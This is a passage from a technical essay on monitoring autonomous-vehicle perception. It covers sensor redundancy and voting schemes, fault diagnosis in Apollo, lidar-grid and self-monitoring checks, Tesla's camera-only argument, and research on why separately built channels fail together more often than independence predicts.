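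Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, say that a self-driving system must fail no more often than human drivers and must also eliminate unreasonable risk. The second requirement matters for blind spots because a foreseeable but rare one would hardly change the average failure rate.

### When the channels disagree

For a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake hard, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz use two-out-of-three voting among camera, radar and lidar. Voting does not work for a question such as where the lane runs, because three systems can give three slightly different answers with no majority. For these cases they propose a rule called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system predicts the lane, the guardian judges whether that prediction is valid, and the fallback makes its own prediction. The car uses the primary's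 answer if the guardian accepts it and the fallback's answer otherwise.

They state that if each system fails independently with probability at most ε, the combination fails with a probability of the order of ε². The reason is that a bad result always takes at least two failures:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability ε².
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is also wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
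- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong, also with probability ε²(1 − ε).

These add up to 3ε² − 2ε³, the formula for two-out-of-three voting. The layout closely resembles Simplex, with the guardian as the monitor. In Simplex, however, the safety guarantee comes from a proof about the monitor and the fallback. Here all three systems may be unverified networks, and the low failure rate depends on assuming that they fail independently.

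*The Safety Shell* (2023), a study of another rule for choosing between complete channels, tested what happens without that independence. In its simulations, two-channel designs had more collisions when a fault affected both channels, although they still kept the car safe in two of the seven tests. Adding a third channel clearly improved the car's ability to keep driving, even though that channel was more limited.

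Not every disagreement between sensors needs a response. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, Weast (2020) argues that a sensing failure matters only if it would make the car break a verifiable safety model, such as a rule for following distance. If the camera and the lidar disagree by half a metre about the position of a parked car on the far side of a junction, one of them is wrong, but braking would achieve nothing. Weast worked for Intel and Mobileye, and the safety model he recommends is Mobileye's own.

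### Using disagreement to locate the fault

By comparing enough channels, a monitor can often identify which one is wrong. Suppose radar and lidar both report a stopped vehicle and the camera does not. A single camera fault would explain the disagreement, whereas if the camera is right, radar and lidar must both have falsely detected the same vehicle.

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, turned this reasoning into a general method based on a diagnostic graph, which links each possible fault to the tests that could reveal it. Their simplest algorithm finds the smallest set of faults that would explain the failed tests. A second algorithm learns from past data how often each test misses a fault or fails without one, then estimates which combination of faults is most likely.

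They applied the method to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in a driving simulator. Apollo uses late fusion, so the monitor could compare the separate object lists from camera, lidar and radar, as well as the fused list. It ran three tests on each of six pairs of lists, for a total of 18. The tests checked for missing or invented objects, wrong positions and wrong labels. The test for missing or invented objects only compares the number of objects in the area that both sensors cover, so it would pass if a camera missed a pedestrian and invented a cyclist in the same frame.

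The number of simultaneous faults such a graph is guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable the tests are. If a test fails whenever at least one of the faults it covers is present, the Apollo graph guarantees a correct diagnosis for up to five faults at once. If a test may also pass when all the faults it covers are present, as when two classifiers trained on similar data make the same mistake, the guarantee covers only three. The easiest tests to build are guaranteed only to pass when nothing is wrong. With these, the graph can't guarantee a correct diagnosis of even one fault, though the monitor may still find the right one.

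In the experiments, the learned algorithm correctly classified 93.3% of the possible faults as present or absent. That figure overstates its ability, because most possible faults are absent at any given moment. It found about 67% of the faults that were present, and about 85% of the faults it reported were real. A simple rule that always attributed the fault to the sensor that engineers trusted least was nearly as accurate, at 92.4%. On the easier question of whether any fault was present, treating every failed test as a fault was correct 89% of the time, against 77% for the learned algorithm, which sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. If the goal is only to decide when the car should slow down, responding to any disagreement may therefore work better than a sophisticated diagnosis.

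Antonante and colleagues also simulated a deer crossing the road. The monitor raised an alarm because the radar detected the deer and the camera did not. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. For a few metres the camera and the lidar both missed it, so every test passed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. Over ten runs at different times of day and in different weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, and the car needed about one second to stop. There were no false alarms. The warning was early enough only because the radar had detected the deer before the other two sensors missed it. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test could keep track of the deer after it leaves one sensor's view, since it has probably not vanished.

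### Checking the object list against a lidar grid

A second complete channel is expensive, and Buerkle and colleagues wanted a check that would run on a small, certifiable processor. Their monitor divides the 100 by 100 metres around the car into half-metre squares. It discards lidar points from the ground or from structures the car can pass under, then uses the rest to estimate the probability that each square contains an obstacle. If a square is very probably occupied and no object on the main system's list covers it, the system has missed something or put it in the wrong place. If a listed object covers no occupied squares, it probably does not exist.

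To test the monitor, the researchers took perfect object lists from the CARLA simulator and moved some objects further away. With half-metre squares, the monitor reliably detected shifts of 0.7 metres or more, catching over 90% of them in a scene with pedestrians. Squares of 0.2 metres reduced the threshold to 0.4 metres. The lidar check raised no false alarms until the added position noise exceeded about 0.3 metres. The researchers did not delete whole objects, so the results do not show how well this version catches a vehicle missing from the list. The guarantee is also one-sided, because an object placed too close is harder to detect, although that error makes the car more cautious.

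A lidar grid of this kind shows where objects are but not how fast they move. Buerkle and colleagues therefore added a check on whether each object's recorded motion stayed within physical limits on acceleration and turning. The check detected sudden speed errors above 2 m/s but constant errors only above 6 m/s, although the team considers an error of 3 m/s large enough to matter. A radar would help because it measures closing speed without needing a motion history.

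On the slower of two test processors, the lidar check took about 18 milliseconds and the motion check about 13, so the whole monitor could run many times a second. The share of position errors the monitor caught levelled off at about 90%, both at a simulated junction and with real lidar recordings from the nuScenes dataset. The errors it missed mostly involved objects hidden behind others, which the car's lidar could not reach.

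### Sensors outside the vehicle

A sensor on a pole at the junction could detect some of those hidden objects. A parked lorry that hides a pedestrian from every sensor on the car may not hide her from a camera or lidar five metres up on the opposite corner. The roadside unit can send its object list to the car by radio, and the car can compare that list with its own, as it does with camera and radar. The unit also has its own power supply and computer, and usually a different manufacturer, so it is independent in more ways than a second sensor on the car's roof.

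This comparison is harder than one between two sensors on the same car, because both lists need the same clock and map coordinates, and radio messages take time. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds. Antonante and colleagues' position test fails at a difference of 2.5 metres, so an uncorrected delay of 0.2 seconds would look like a perception fault even if both sensors were right. Dense fog can also degrade the cameras and lidars on both the pole and the car. A roadside unit helps only where someone has installed one, so a car that drives elsewhere must be safe without it.

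### What robotaxis carry in 2026

Waymo's robotaxis carry all three kinds of sensor. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and an array of external microphones for its sixth-generation system, with overlapping views up to 500 metres from the car. Waymo (2026) announced in February that this system was beginning fully autonomous operations. It keeps every kind of sensor from the previous generation but uses fewer of them. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*, which puts the overall reduction in sensors at 42%.

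Mobileye claims that each of its channels can drive a car safely alone, but a car with three kinds of sensor does not necessarily have three such channels. CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cameras, radar and lidar "work as a unified system". Waymo also describes redundancy as essential for safe backup functions. Neither statement establishes that Waymo's car could drive safely on one kind of sensor alone.

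By contrast, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz class Tesla's system in their slides as camera-only and end-to-end, meaning that one network handles the whole task from images to driving. A car with only cameras can still compare the results of different algorithms. Mobileye's camera channel, for example, detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance in a single image and by triangulating between several cameras. The two methods can catch some of each other's mistakes, but both depend on the same cameras.

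## The case for a system that monitors its own perception

A car with only cameras has no other kind of sensor to check them against, so any onboard monitor has to work with the camera images and the network that processes them. Supporters of internal monitoring think this is enough, or at least that it improves safety more than spending the same money on extra sensors, because a perception system can learn to recognise when it is unreliable. Tesla is the best-known company building camera-only cars, although its public argument is mostly about which sensors a car needs for driving and much less about monitors.

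### Why an external monitor may be no simpler

Suppose a plastic bag blows across the road and the learned controller correctly drives on. A monitor that only measures occupied space may brake as hard for the bag as it would for a child. To tell the two apart, the monitor has to interpret the scene. Ferreira and colleagues hold that only deep neural networks can detect pedestrians in colour images in uncontrolled settings such as streets. The monitor would then contain a learned network with its own blind spots, and engineers could not verify it any better than they can verify the controller. Adding a third network to check the second would raise the same problem.

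The argument is strong against a monitor that has to choose between responses. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, so it has to tell them apart. The argument is weaker against a monitor that intervenes only at the last moment before a collision. Bansal and colleagues showed that such a monitor doesn't need object labels, though without them it sometimes brakes needlessly for bags.

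Supporters also point out that an internal monitor can use information that no external monitor has. Suppose a detector discards every candidate object with a score below 0.5. If it gives a faint pedestrian 0.48, it outputs the same empty list as it would for an empty road, but an internal monitor can read the 0.48. Engineers can also record the network's internal values on the training images and compare the values for each new image with that record. Lidar readings, however precise, do not show whether the camera network has trained on similar images.

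An internal monitor might also react sooner than one that compares two channels, which raises no alarm until their outputs differ. As fog thickens, the images become unusual before the network misses anything, so the car could slow down in advance.

### Tesla's argument against radar

Until 2021, Tesla's cars combined cameras with a forward radar. In a quarterly update attached to its *Form 8-K* (2021), Tesla said it believed that "a vision-only system is ultimately all that is needed for full autonomy", and added that radar was becoming unnecessary earlier than expected. Soon afterwards it stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y in North America.

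Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, explained the decision in a talk reported in CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop*. He quoted a tweet in which Elon Musk, the chief executive, asked, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" and chose vision because it is much more precise. Karpathy said that vision was becoming roughly 100 times better than radar, and that a sensor so much worse mainly adds noise.

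Suppose the camera's typical error in an object's sideways position is 0.2 metres and the radar's is 2 metres, and the errors are independent. The best combination gives the camera about 99% of the weight and has a typical error of 0.199 metres, so the radar brings almost no improvement. A plain average of the two has a typical error of about 1 metre, five times worse than the camera alone. Adding a much weaker sensor can therefore make the estimate much worse if engineers combine the two badly, and improves it very little even if they combine them well.

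However, these errors are averages over all conditions. In low sun, the camera may lose a stopped car completely while the radar still returns an echo, and the weights should then be almost reversed. To make that change, the software must detect that the camera is failing, which is the job of an internal monitor. Good sensor fusion therefore needs internal monitoring too, but the monitor's alarm can help find the stopped car only if the vehicle has radar.

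Musk has since gone further, and Electrek (2025) quotes him as writing that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention", meaning that the car has no clear way to decide which sensor is right. Electrek also mentions reports that Tesla engineers had tried to persuade him to keep the radar. Deciding which sensor is right is hard for a controller that must pick one description of the road. A monitor can instead slow the car until the sensors agree, but then every false radar echo, such as one from a drain cover, also slows the car.

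Tesla's record on needless slowing is inconclusive. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that complaints about sudden slowing for no visible reason increased when Tesla switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone, contrary to Musk's argument. But complaints also increased after Tesla announced a recall over phantom braking, so publicity may account for part of the rise. Incidents fell after software updates in 2022, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026. The decline suggests that better software can remove much of the problem without radar, but it doesn't show how a car with both sensors and the same software would have performed.

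Each additional sensor adds engineering work as well as the price of the part. Brad Ideas' *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors* summarises an interview in which Karpathy said that engineers have to calibrate every sensor, write and maintain software for it, process its data, and adapt all of this when a supplier changes the part. He considered a large fleet that gathers data more valuable than additional sensors. Tesla's *TSLA Q2 2021 Update* (2021) likewise credits the launch of its camera-only system mainly to data from more than a million cars. Manufacturers can also improve the software in cars that customers already own, but they usually cannot add a new sensor to them.

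Lidar's price matters less for a robotaxi than for a car sold to a consumer. Teslarati quotes Uber's chief executive as saying that a solid-state lidar, which has no rotating unit, costs $500. Brad Ideas estimates that each part adds two to five times its cost to a car's list price, so this one would add $1,000 to $2,500. For a robotaxi that drives 300,000 kilometres, $500 is less than a fifth of a cent per kilometre. Jesse Levinson, co-founder of the robotaxi company Zoox, told Brad Ideas that extra sensors add work and noise, but that good sensor fusion can extract the true signal and the benefit is worth it.

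Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, restated the company's position at a conference in January 2026, saying that "the self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", since the cameras already supply enough information and the difficulty is extracting it (Tesla North, *Tesla AI Chief*, 2026). People drive with their eyes, which is good evidence that cameras can be enough for human-level driving in ordinary conditions. Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo grants this in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, but objects that a car meant to be much safer than a human driver stops improving too early if its sensing is weak. People also crash in glare and fog, so human driving is a poor guide to what cameras can achieve in those conditions.

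NHTSA has asked Tesla for the material behind an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* notes that the document's contents are not public and that its title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

The simplest internal monitor computes a number for each image and raises an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. The number can be a confidence score, which measures how strongly the network's output favors one answer, or a distance score, which measures how far the image lies from the training images. Engineers use distance scores to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data.

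A common distance score is the Mahalanobis distance. For two internal values of a network, its square is:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Here a and b are the numbers of standard deviations by which the two values differ from their training averages, and r is the correlation between them in training. Suppose the two values usually rise and fall together, with r = 0.8. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average for a new image, D² is 0.9 / 0.36 = 2.5. If one is 1.5 above and the other is 1.5 below, D² is 8.1 / 0.36 = 22.5.

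If the values follow a bell curve, 99% of training images score below about 9.2, so a monitor with that threshold accepts the first image and rejects the second. Only about one ordinary image in 77,000 would score 22.5 or more. One of Dario and colleagues' runway monitors checked each value's range separately. A monitor like that would accept both images, because 1.5 standard deviations is unremarkable for either value alone. The same formula extends to the hundreds of such values in a real network by using a matrix of correlations.

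*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a cruder version by Cheng and colleagues. It stores which neurons were active for the training images and counts how many differ for a new image.

Confidence can be more informative when it comes from several versions of a network. Suppose two versions must choose between steering left and right. If each gives both directions 50%, the scene is probably ambiguous. If one gives 100% to left and the other 100% to right, the average is still 50% for each direction, but the versions have learned different answers, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Mutual information distinguishes the two cases. It is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual versions, which is 1 − 1 = 0 bits in the first case and 1 − 0 = 1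 bit in the second. Michelmore and colleagues, whose work Rahman and colleagues review, found mutual information to be a promising sign of an approaching crash in a driving simulator.

In principle, these scores can detect objects that the network has no category for. Ferreira and colleagues describe a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes with no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, any label the network could give it is wrong, so the best it can do is reject the input. The car must then respond in a way that doesn't depend on identifying the object.

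An unfamiliar input may be harmless, though, and Ferreira and colleagues stress that a familiar one can still be dangerous. The network may have no trouble detecting a car painted in a pattern it has never processed, yet miss an ordinary pedestrian in normal conditions. They therefore want engineers to judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches, not by the unusual images it flags.

### Networks that predict the main network's errors

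A learned error predictor is a second network trained directly to detect the main network's wrong predictions. Engineers run the main network on labelled images and mark each result as right or wrong, then train the second network to predict these marks from the image, the main network's internal values, or its output. On the road, where there are no labels, the second network runs alongside the main network and estimates whether the current result is wrong.

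Researchers used this idea before deep learning became common. Rahman and colleagues trace it to a program that judged whether software had correctly located a person's limbs in an image. Daftry and colleagues later trained a model to predict when a small drone would fail to navigate safely, using the camera image and the apparent motion between frames. Rabiee and colleagues built a system for obstacle-avoiding robots that marks small patches of the image where the main system is likely to miss an obstacle or report one that does not exist.

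Missed objects are the hardest case because they usually have no score to inspect. One of Rahman's monitors searches the detector's feature maps for places where the detector has probably missed an object. These maps are grids of internal values that correspond to areas of the image. An external monitor that received only the final object list could not do this search.

ConfidNet, another method in the survey, replaces the usual confidence score with an estimate of the probability that the main network gives to the true class. Suppose a network classifies a real pedestrian and outputs 0.20 for pedestrian, 0.75 for statue and 0.05 for pole. The usual score is the highest value, 0.75, which looks fairly confident, but the true-class probability is 0.20. With three classes, a true-class probability below one third means the network is wrong, because another class must be above one third. A value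 above one half means it is right, because no other class can be higher. The true class is unknown on the road, so ConfidNet learns to estimate this probability from labelled training images. A good estimate would flag the kind of error that Yang and Wang's rule missed, where the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as a statue.

An error predictor can detect any kind of failure that leaves a recognisable pattern in the data and appeared often enough in its training. But if the main network fails on one image in 10,000, a million labelled images contain only about 100 failures to learn from, and the rarest kinds may not appear at all. The predictor is also a learned network, and if it trains on the same images as the main network, it has the same gaps.

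Robots that often return to the same places can also learn from earlier visits. Gurau and colleagues used a pedestrian detector's past performance at a location to predict how well it would perform there, and allowed the robot to drive itself only where the predicted performance was good enough.

### Checks of consistency

Consistency checks don't need labelled failures, because they rely on facts that hold in every scene. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary vehicle gets 1.4 metres closer every tenth of a second. If the network's successive distance estimates are 40.0, 38.6 and 45.2 metres, at least one is wrong.

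The check also detects some steady errors. If the network overestimates every distance by 20%, the reported distance falls by about 16.7 metres in a second, although the car has moved only 13.9 metres. But if the network adds five metres to every distance, the reported distance still falls at the right rate, so the check misses the error. It also misses any object that the network never detects.

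A related check changes the image in a way that should not affect the answer. Yang and colleagues (a different team from Yang and Wang) ran networks that locate the parts of an object on an image and its mirror image, then compared the results. Rahman and colleagues report that the difference between the two answers, which can be computed without knowing the correct answer, correlated strongly with the true error. The check exposes unstable answers, but it misses a mistake that the network makes in both versions because the two answers still agree.

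### Monitors for robot policies

There are new versions of these checks for robot arms. A robot policy is a network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements at a time. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, executes the first eight and then plans 16 more. The last eight movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one, so a monitor can compare them. The policy is consistent if both plans put the gripper within a centimetre of the same place, but something has probably gone wrong if the old plan reaches for a cup and the new one moves away from it.

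However, two different plans can both be good, such as passing a bottle on its left or on its right. The monitor can allow for this by drawing many plans at each step and comparing them with those from the step before. If half the plans go left and half go right at both steps, the two sets match, even if the robot chooses left at one step and right at the next. Engineers can set the alarm threshold from successful runs, so they do not need examples of every failure.

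This comparison detects erratic behaviour but not a consistent mistake. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it away, but whose gripper closes without securing the cup. The policy might still produce smooth, consistent plans as it moves the empty gripper to the sink.

A monitor can use a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, to check whether the task is progressing, based on the instruction and some recent camera frames. If the frames show the cup still on the table, the model can report that the task has stalled. These models are usually too slow to check every movement, so they are better suited to detecting a stalled task than an imminent collision. The check must also concern something the camera can show. Gao and colleagues note that successful washing movements do not establish that a cup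 is clean, so cleanliness needs its own criterion. The model normally uses the robot's own cameras, so it adds a second algorithm but no second sensor.

### What the sensor data do not contain

All these methods share a limit that better training cannot remove. In the opening example, the sun drives part of the image to maximum brightness. If the stopped car lies entirely within that part, its pixels have the same values as those of an empty road. Any program that receives identical images must treat the two scenes identically, whether it computes a distance score, predicts errors or compares frames. This is an instance of the data processing inequality from information theory, by which no processing of an image can increase the information it carries about the scene. An earlier frame helps only if the car was visible in it.

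A monitor can still detect that information is missing. It can count the pixels at maximum brightness to check whether it has usable data for the middle of the road, and slow the car if it doesn't. Tesla's cars run checks of this type for blocked cameras. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* concerns a recall to enable one for the cameras in the posts between the front and rear doors. Tesla says the cars were safe without it, because the cameras' views overlap and lane changes remain safe with one of them blocked. Overlapping cameras help much less when glare obscures the forward view.

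Sometimes an image shows no sign that information is missing. A pale trailer can match the sky behind it without any pixel reaching maximum brightness. The image is then sharp, well exposed and similar to thousands of training images of open road, so a distance score stays low and successive frames agree. Gao and colleagues give further examples from robotics, where an image may show an object's shape but leave its mass or friction uncertain. A robot can resolve some of this uncertainty with a small push, but a car can only drive closer, which may reveal the trailer's edge too late to stop. Radar and lidar have ambiguous scenes too, but a trailer that blends into the sky in a camera image will usually still reflect a radar signal.

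## The case against assuming that separate channels fail independently

A radar would probably detect the pale trailer that a camera misses, but a safety calculation has to include how often both would miss it. Mobileye gets this figure by multiplying the two channels' failure rates, and the table of voting rules for braking uses the same method. Multiplying is correct only if the channels fail independently, meaning that when one fails, the other is no more likely to fail. The main reasons to doubt this come from research on conventional software, where engineers made the same assumption about separately written programs.

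In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without discussing it. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Supporters of the method expected different teams to make different mistakes, so that a majority would almost never be wrong. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention two early uses with two programs each. The system that moved the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310's wings disconnected itself if its programs disagreed by more than a set amount, and Swedish State Railways turned signals red if its two programs gave different results.

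The idea is still current. In *Diverse Redundancy & Testability*, a set of slides from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Saxena (2021) recommends redundant systems with different designs for cars and lists N-version programming among the precedents. Language models have made extra versions easy to write, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with them.

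### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program separately. It had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

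Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times in the million tests. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some pairs of versions failed together far more often than this average suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests. Version 20, from California, failed 936, including all 323 that version 8 failed. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed together about once in three million tests. Although version 20 was right on 99.9% of all tests, it would have been useless as a backup for version 8.

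Some students made the same mistakes without copying each other. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two possible arrangements. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on every input where the second failed.

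About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, further testing could make each channel more reliable but also make its remaining failures more likely to coincide with the other channel's.

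### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics of the Knight and Leveson experiment were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections and answers them. Avizienis considered the experiment a test of a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. The critics also thought that the task was too small to allow much diversity and that 200 acceptance tests were too few.

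Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of Kelly's studies, although they acknowledged that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. They also argued that UCLA's newer experiment allowed less diversity than theirs because its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms.

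The critics had reported only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed from six programs before acceptance. This does not show that the programs failed independently, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence. A later NASA experiment, in which Kelly took part, did test for it, using 20 programs, 921,000 inputs and a development method closely related to UCLA's. Its results were also inconsistent with independence.

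Joseph made a better point about what counts as a failure. If two programs are wrong in different ways, their outputs disagree, and a comparison can still raise an alarm. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is true of an interceptor, but a car can often respond to a disagreement by slowing down. Joseph's point does not help with missed obstacles, however, because a yes-or-no question such as whether the lane is empty has only one wrong answer, so two channels that both miss a stopped car will agree.

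Using several versions still improved average reliability in the experiment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that groups of three of the same programs, with majority voting, were on average more than ten times as reliable as single programs. On average, a single program failed about 700 times per million inputs and a group of three about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed about once per million inputs. Some groups of three were also considerably less reliable than some single programs, so an engineer can infer little about a particular system from the average.

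Another experiment in the same review is closer to a monitor with a fallback. Professional programmers wrote two versions of a system to commercial standards. A test checked the first version's result and switched to the second version if it was unacceptable. This masked about 70% of the first version's failures. That is a useful improvement, but at 70% coverage the accident rate falls only to about a third of its original level.

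All these programs were short, and most of the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson say their result may not extend to other applications. But professional experience gave no obvious protection, since one participant with more than ten years of it made faults that coincided with those of a student who had none.

### Why separate development is not enough

Suppose two teams never communicate and share no code, data or parts. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that on average their products will still fail together more often than independence predicts. Their argument starts from the difficulty of a situation x, written θ(x), which is the probability that a randomly chosen team's product fails in that situation. If two teams work separately, the probability that both products fail in situation x is:

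θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

Nobody knows in advance which situation a car will meet next, so the overall rate is the average of θ² across all situations, with common situations counting for more. Writing E for this average and Var for the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The independence assumption keeps only the first term, (E[θ])², and drops the variance. Because a variance can't be negative, this estimate is never too high. It is exactly right only if every situation is equally difficult, which is implausible for driving. Low failure rates do not make the channels independent, because variation in difficulty still correlates their failures.

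Suppose 99% of situations are easy, with a failure probability of 0.0001, and 1% are hard, with a failure probability of 0.1. Each channel's average failure probability is:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0011

If the channels were independent, both would fail with probability 0.0011², or about 1.2 in a million. The correct figure is:

0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001

In this example, both channels fail together in 1 in 10,000 situations, about 83 times as often as they would if they failed independently. The only connection between them is that the same situations are hard for both. When the first channel fails, there is a 91% chance that the situation is hard, and the second channel fails in one in ten hard situations. The second channel therefore misses about 9% of the first channel's failures, although it fails in only 0.11% of situations overall. An engineer who tested the second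 channel alone might claim that it catches 99.9% of the first channel's failures, when it actually catches about 91%.

With these numbers, two-out-of-three voting would also miss more hazards, about 280 per million instead of the four expected if channels failed independently. Voting can even be less reliable than a single channel. If a situation defeats 60% of the channels that teams might build, a vote among three of them is wrong 65% of the time.

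The example also shows that engineering effort prevents more coincident failures when it goes toward hard situations. Eliminating every failure in easy situations would lower each channel's failure rate by 9% but leave the rate of coincident failures almost unchanged. Halving each channel's failure rate in hard situations would cut coincident failures to a quarter.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated a case with milder differences in difficulty between inputs. About 99% of inputs never caused a failure, and the hardest caused only 10% of programs to fail. The average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote would need five programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but 17 under this model. These figures are only illustrative, because Eckhardt and Lee had no data on the distribution of difficulty and had to assume one.

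Their result is also an average over all the pairs of products that teams might have built. One pair may share no failures, while another may share all of them, as versions 8 and 20 did. Measuring θ for a given situation would take many separately built products, which a real software project never has. Researchers can come closer to measuring it with neural networks, because training 20 networks costs much less than employing 20 teams.

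### The same problem in hardware

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a similar model by Hughes for physical parts. Suppose an emergency cooling system has two identical pumps and needs only one. If the first fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the second is more likely than usual to fail too. Similarly, if one camera fails in heavy spray, a second camera of the same model in the same spray is more likely than usual to fail.

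Engineers often summarise this risk with a beta factor, the probability that a common cause has disabled the other channels when one fails. In the limited hardware data that Littlewood cites, it ranges from 0.07 to 0.4. If those figures applied to a monitor and a controller, the monitor could catch at most 93% of the controller's failures with a beta factor of 0.07 and 60% with 0.4, however good its algorithm. The data don't come from cars, so these limits are only a rough guide.

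A single beta factor may also be misleading. If engineers remove the ordinary failures of each channel but not the common causes, beta rises as the channels improve. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether this happens.

### Littlewood and Miller's reply

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that one measure of difficulty applies to both teams. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If engineers deliberately use two different methods, A and B, a situation that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes:

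P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if situations that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the channels then fail together less often than independence predicts.

Suppose a camera channel fails with probability 0.1 in low sun, and a radar channel fails with probability 0.1 beside metal barriers that produce confusing echoes. Each condition occurs in 1% of situations, the two never occur together, and both channels otherwise fail with probability 0.0001. Each channel's average failure probability is 0.0011, as before. But the channels now fail together in about 0.2 situations per million, compared with 1.2 if their failures were independent and 100 when the same situations made both likely to fail.

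This is the best theoretical support for using sensors of different kinds, but it is fragile, because one rare weakness shared by both channels can outweigh all the benefit of their opposite weaknesses. If a third condition, such as an object that neither team thought of, occurs in 0.1% of situations and makes each channel fail with probability 0.1, the rate at which both fail rises from 0.2 to 10 per million. That is about seven times the rate now expected if the channels failed independently.

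Negative covariance seems hard to achieve in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the 27 programs and a negative one in data from another, rather contrived experiment. They expect the correlation to be positive in most real projects. Even with a positive correlation, two different methods should be better than one method used twice, provided they are about equally reliable. A very different method may still be a bad choice if it fails much more often.

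The review also says that using different sensors makes it less likely that one physical cause will disable both channels, but gives no assurance against mistakes in the software that interprets their signals. If the camera team and the radar team both wrote tracking software that drops any object hidden for more than two seconds, both channels could lose a cyclist who passes behind a parked van.

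Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom. Mobileye's saving in test hours depends on independence, because measuring how often two channels fail together takes about as long as testing a single fused system to the same target. Littlewood and Rushby later worked out a weaker claim that can replace independence in a safety argument.

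### What a controller and its monitor can share

Engineers can look for common causes of failure before any test reveals them. The following examples concern a car whose controller and monitor have different sensors.

| Shared cause | How it can defeat both channels | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Dense fog shortens the range of the camera and the lidar | Add a radar |
| Dirt | Spray from a lorry covers both sensor windows | Place the sensors apart and clean them separately |
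| Mounting | A knock bends the bracket that holds both sensors | Use separate brackets |
| Power | A voltage drop restarts both computers | Give each its own supply |
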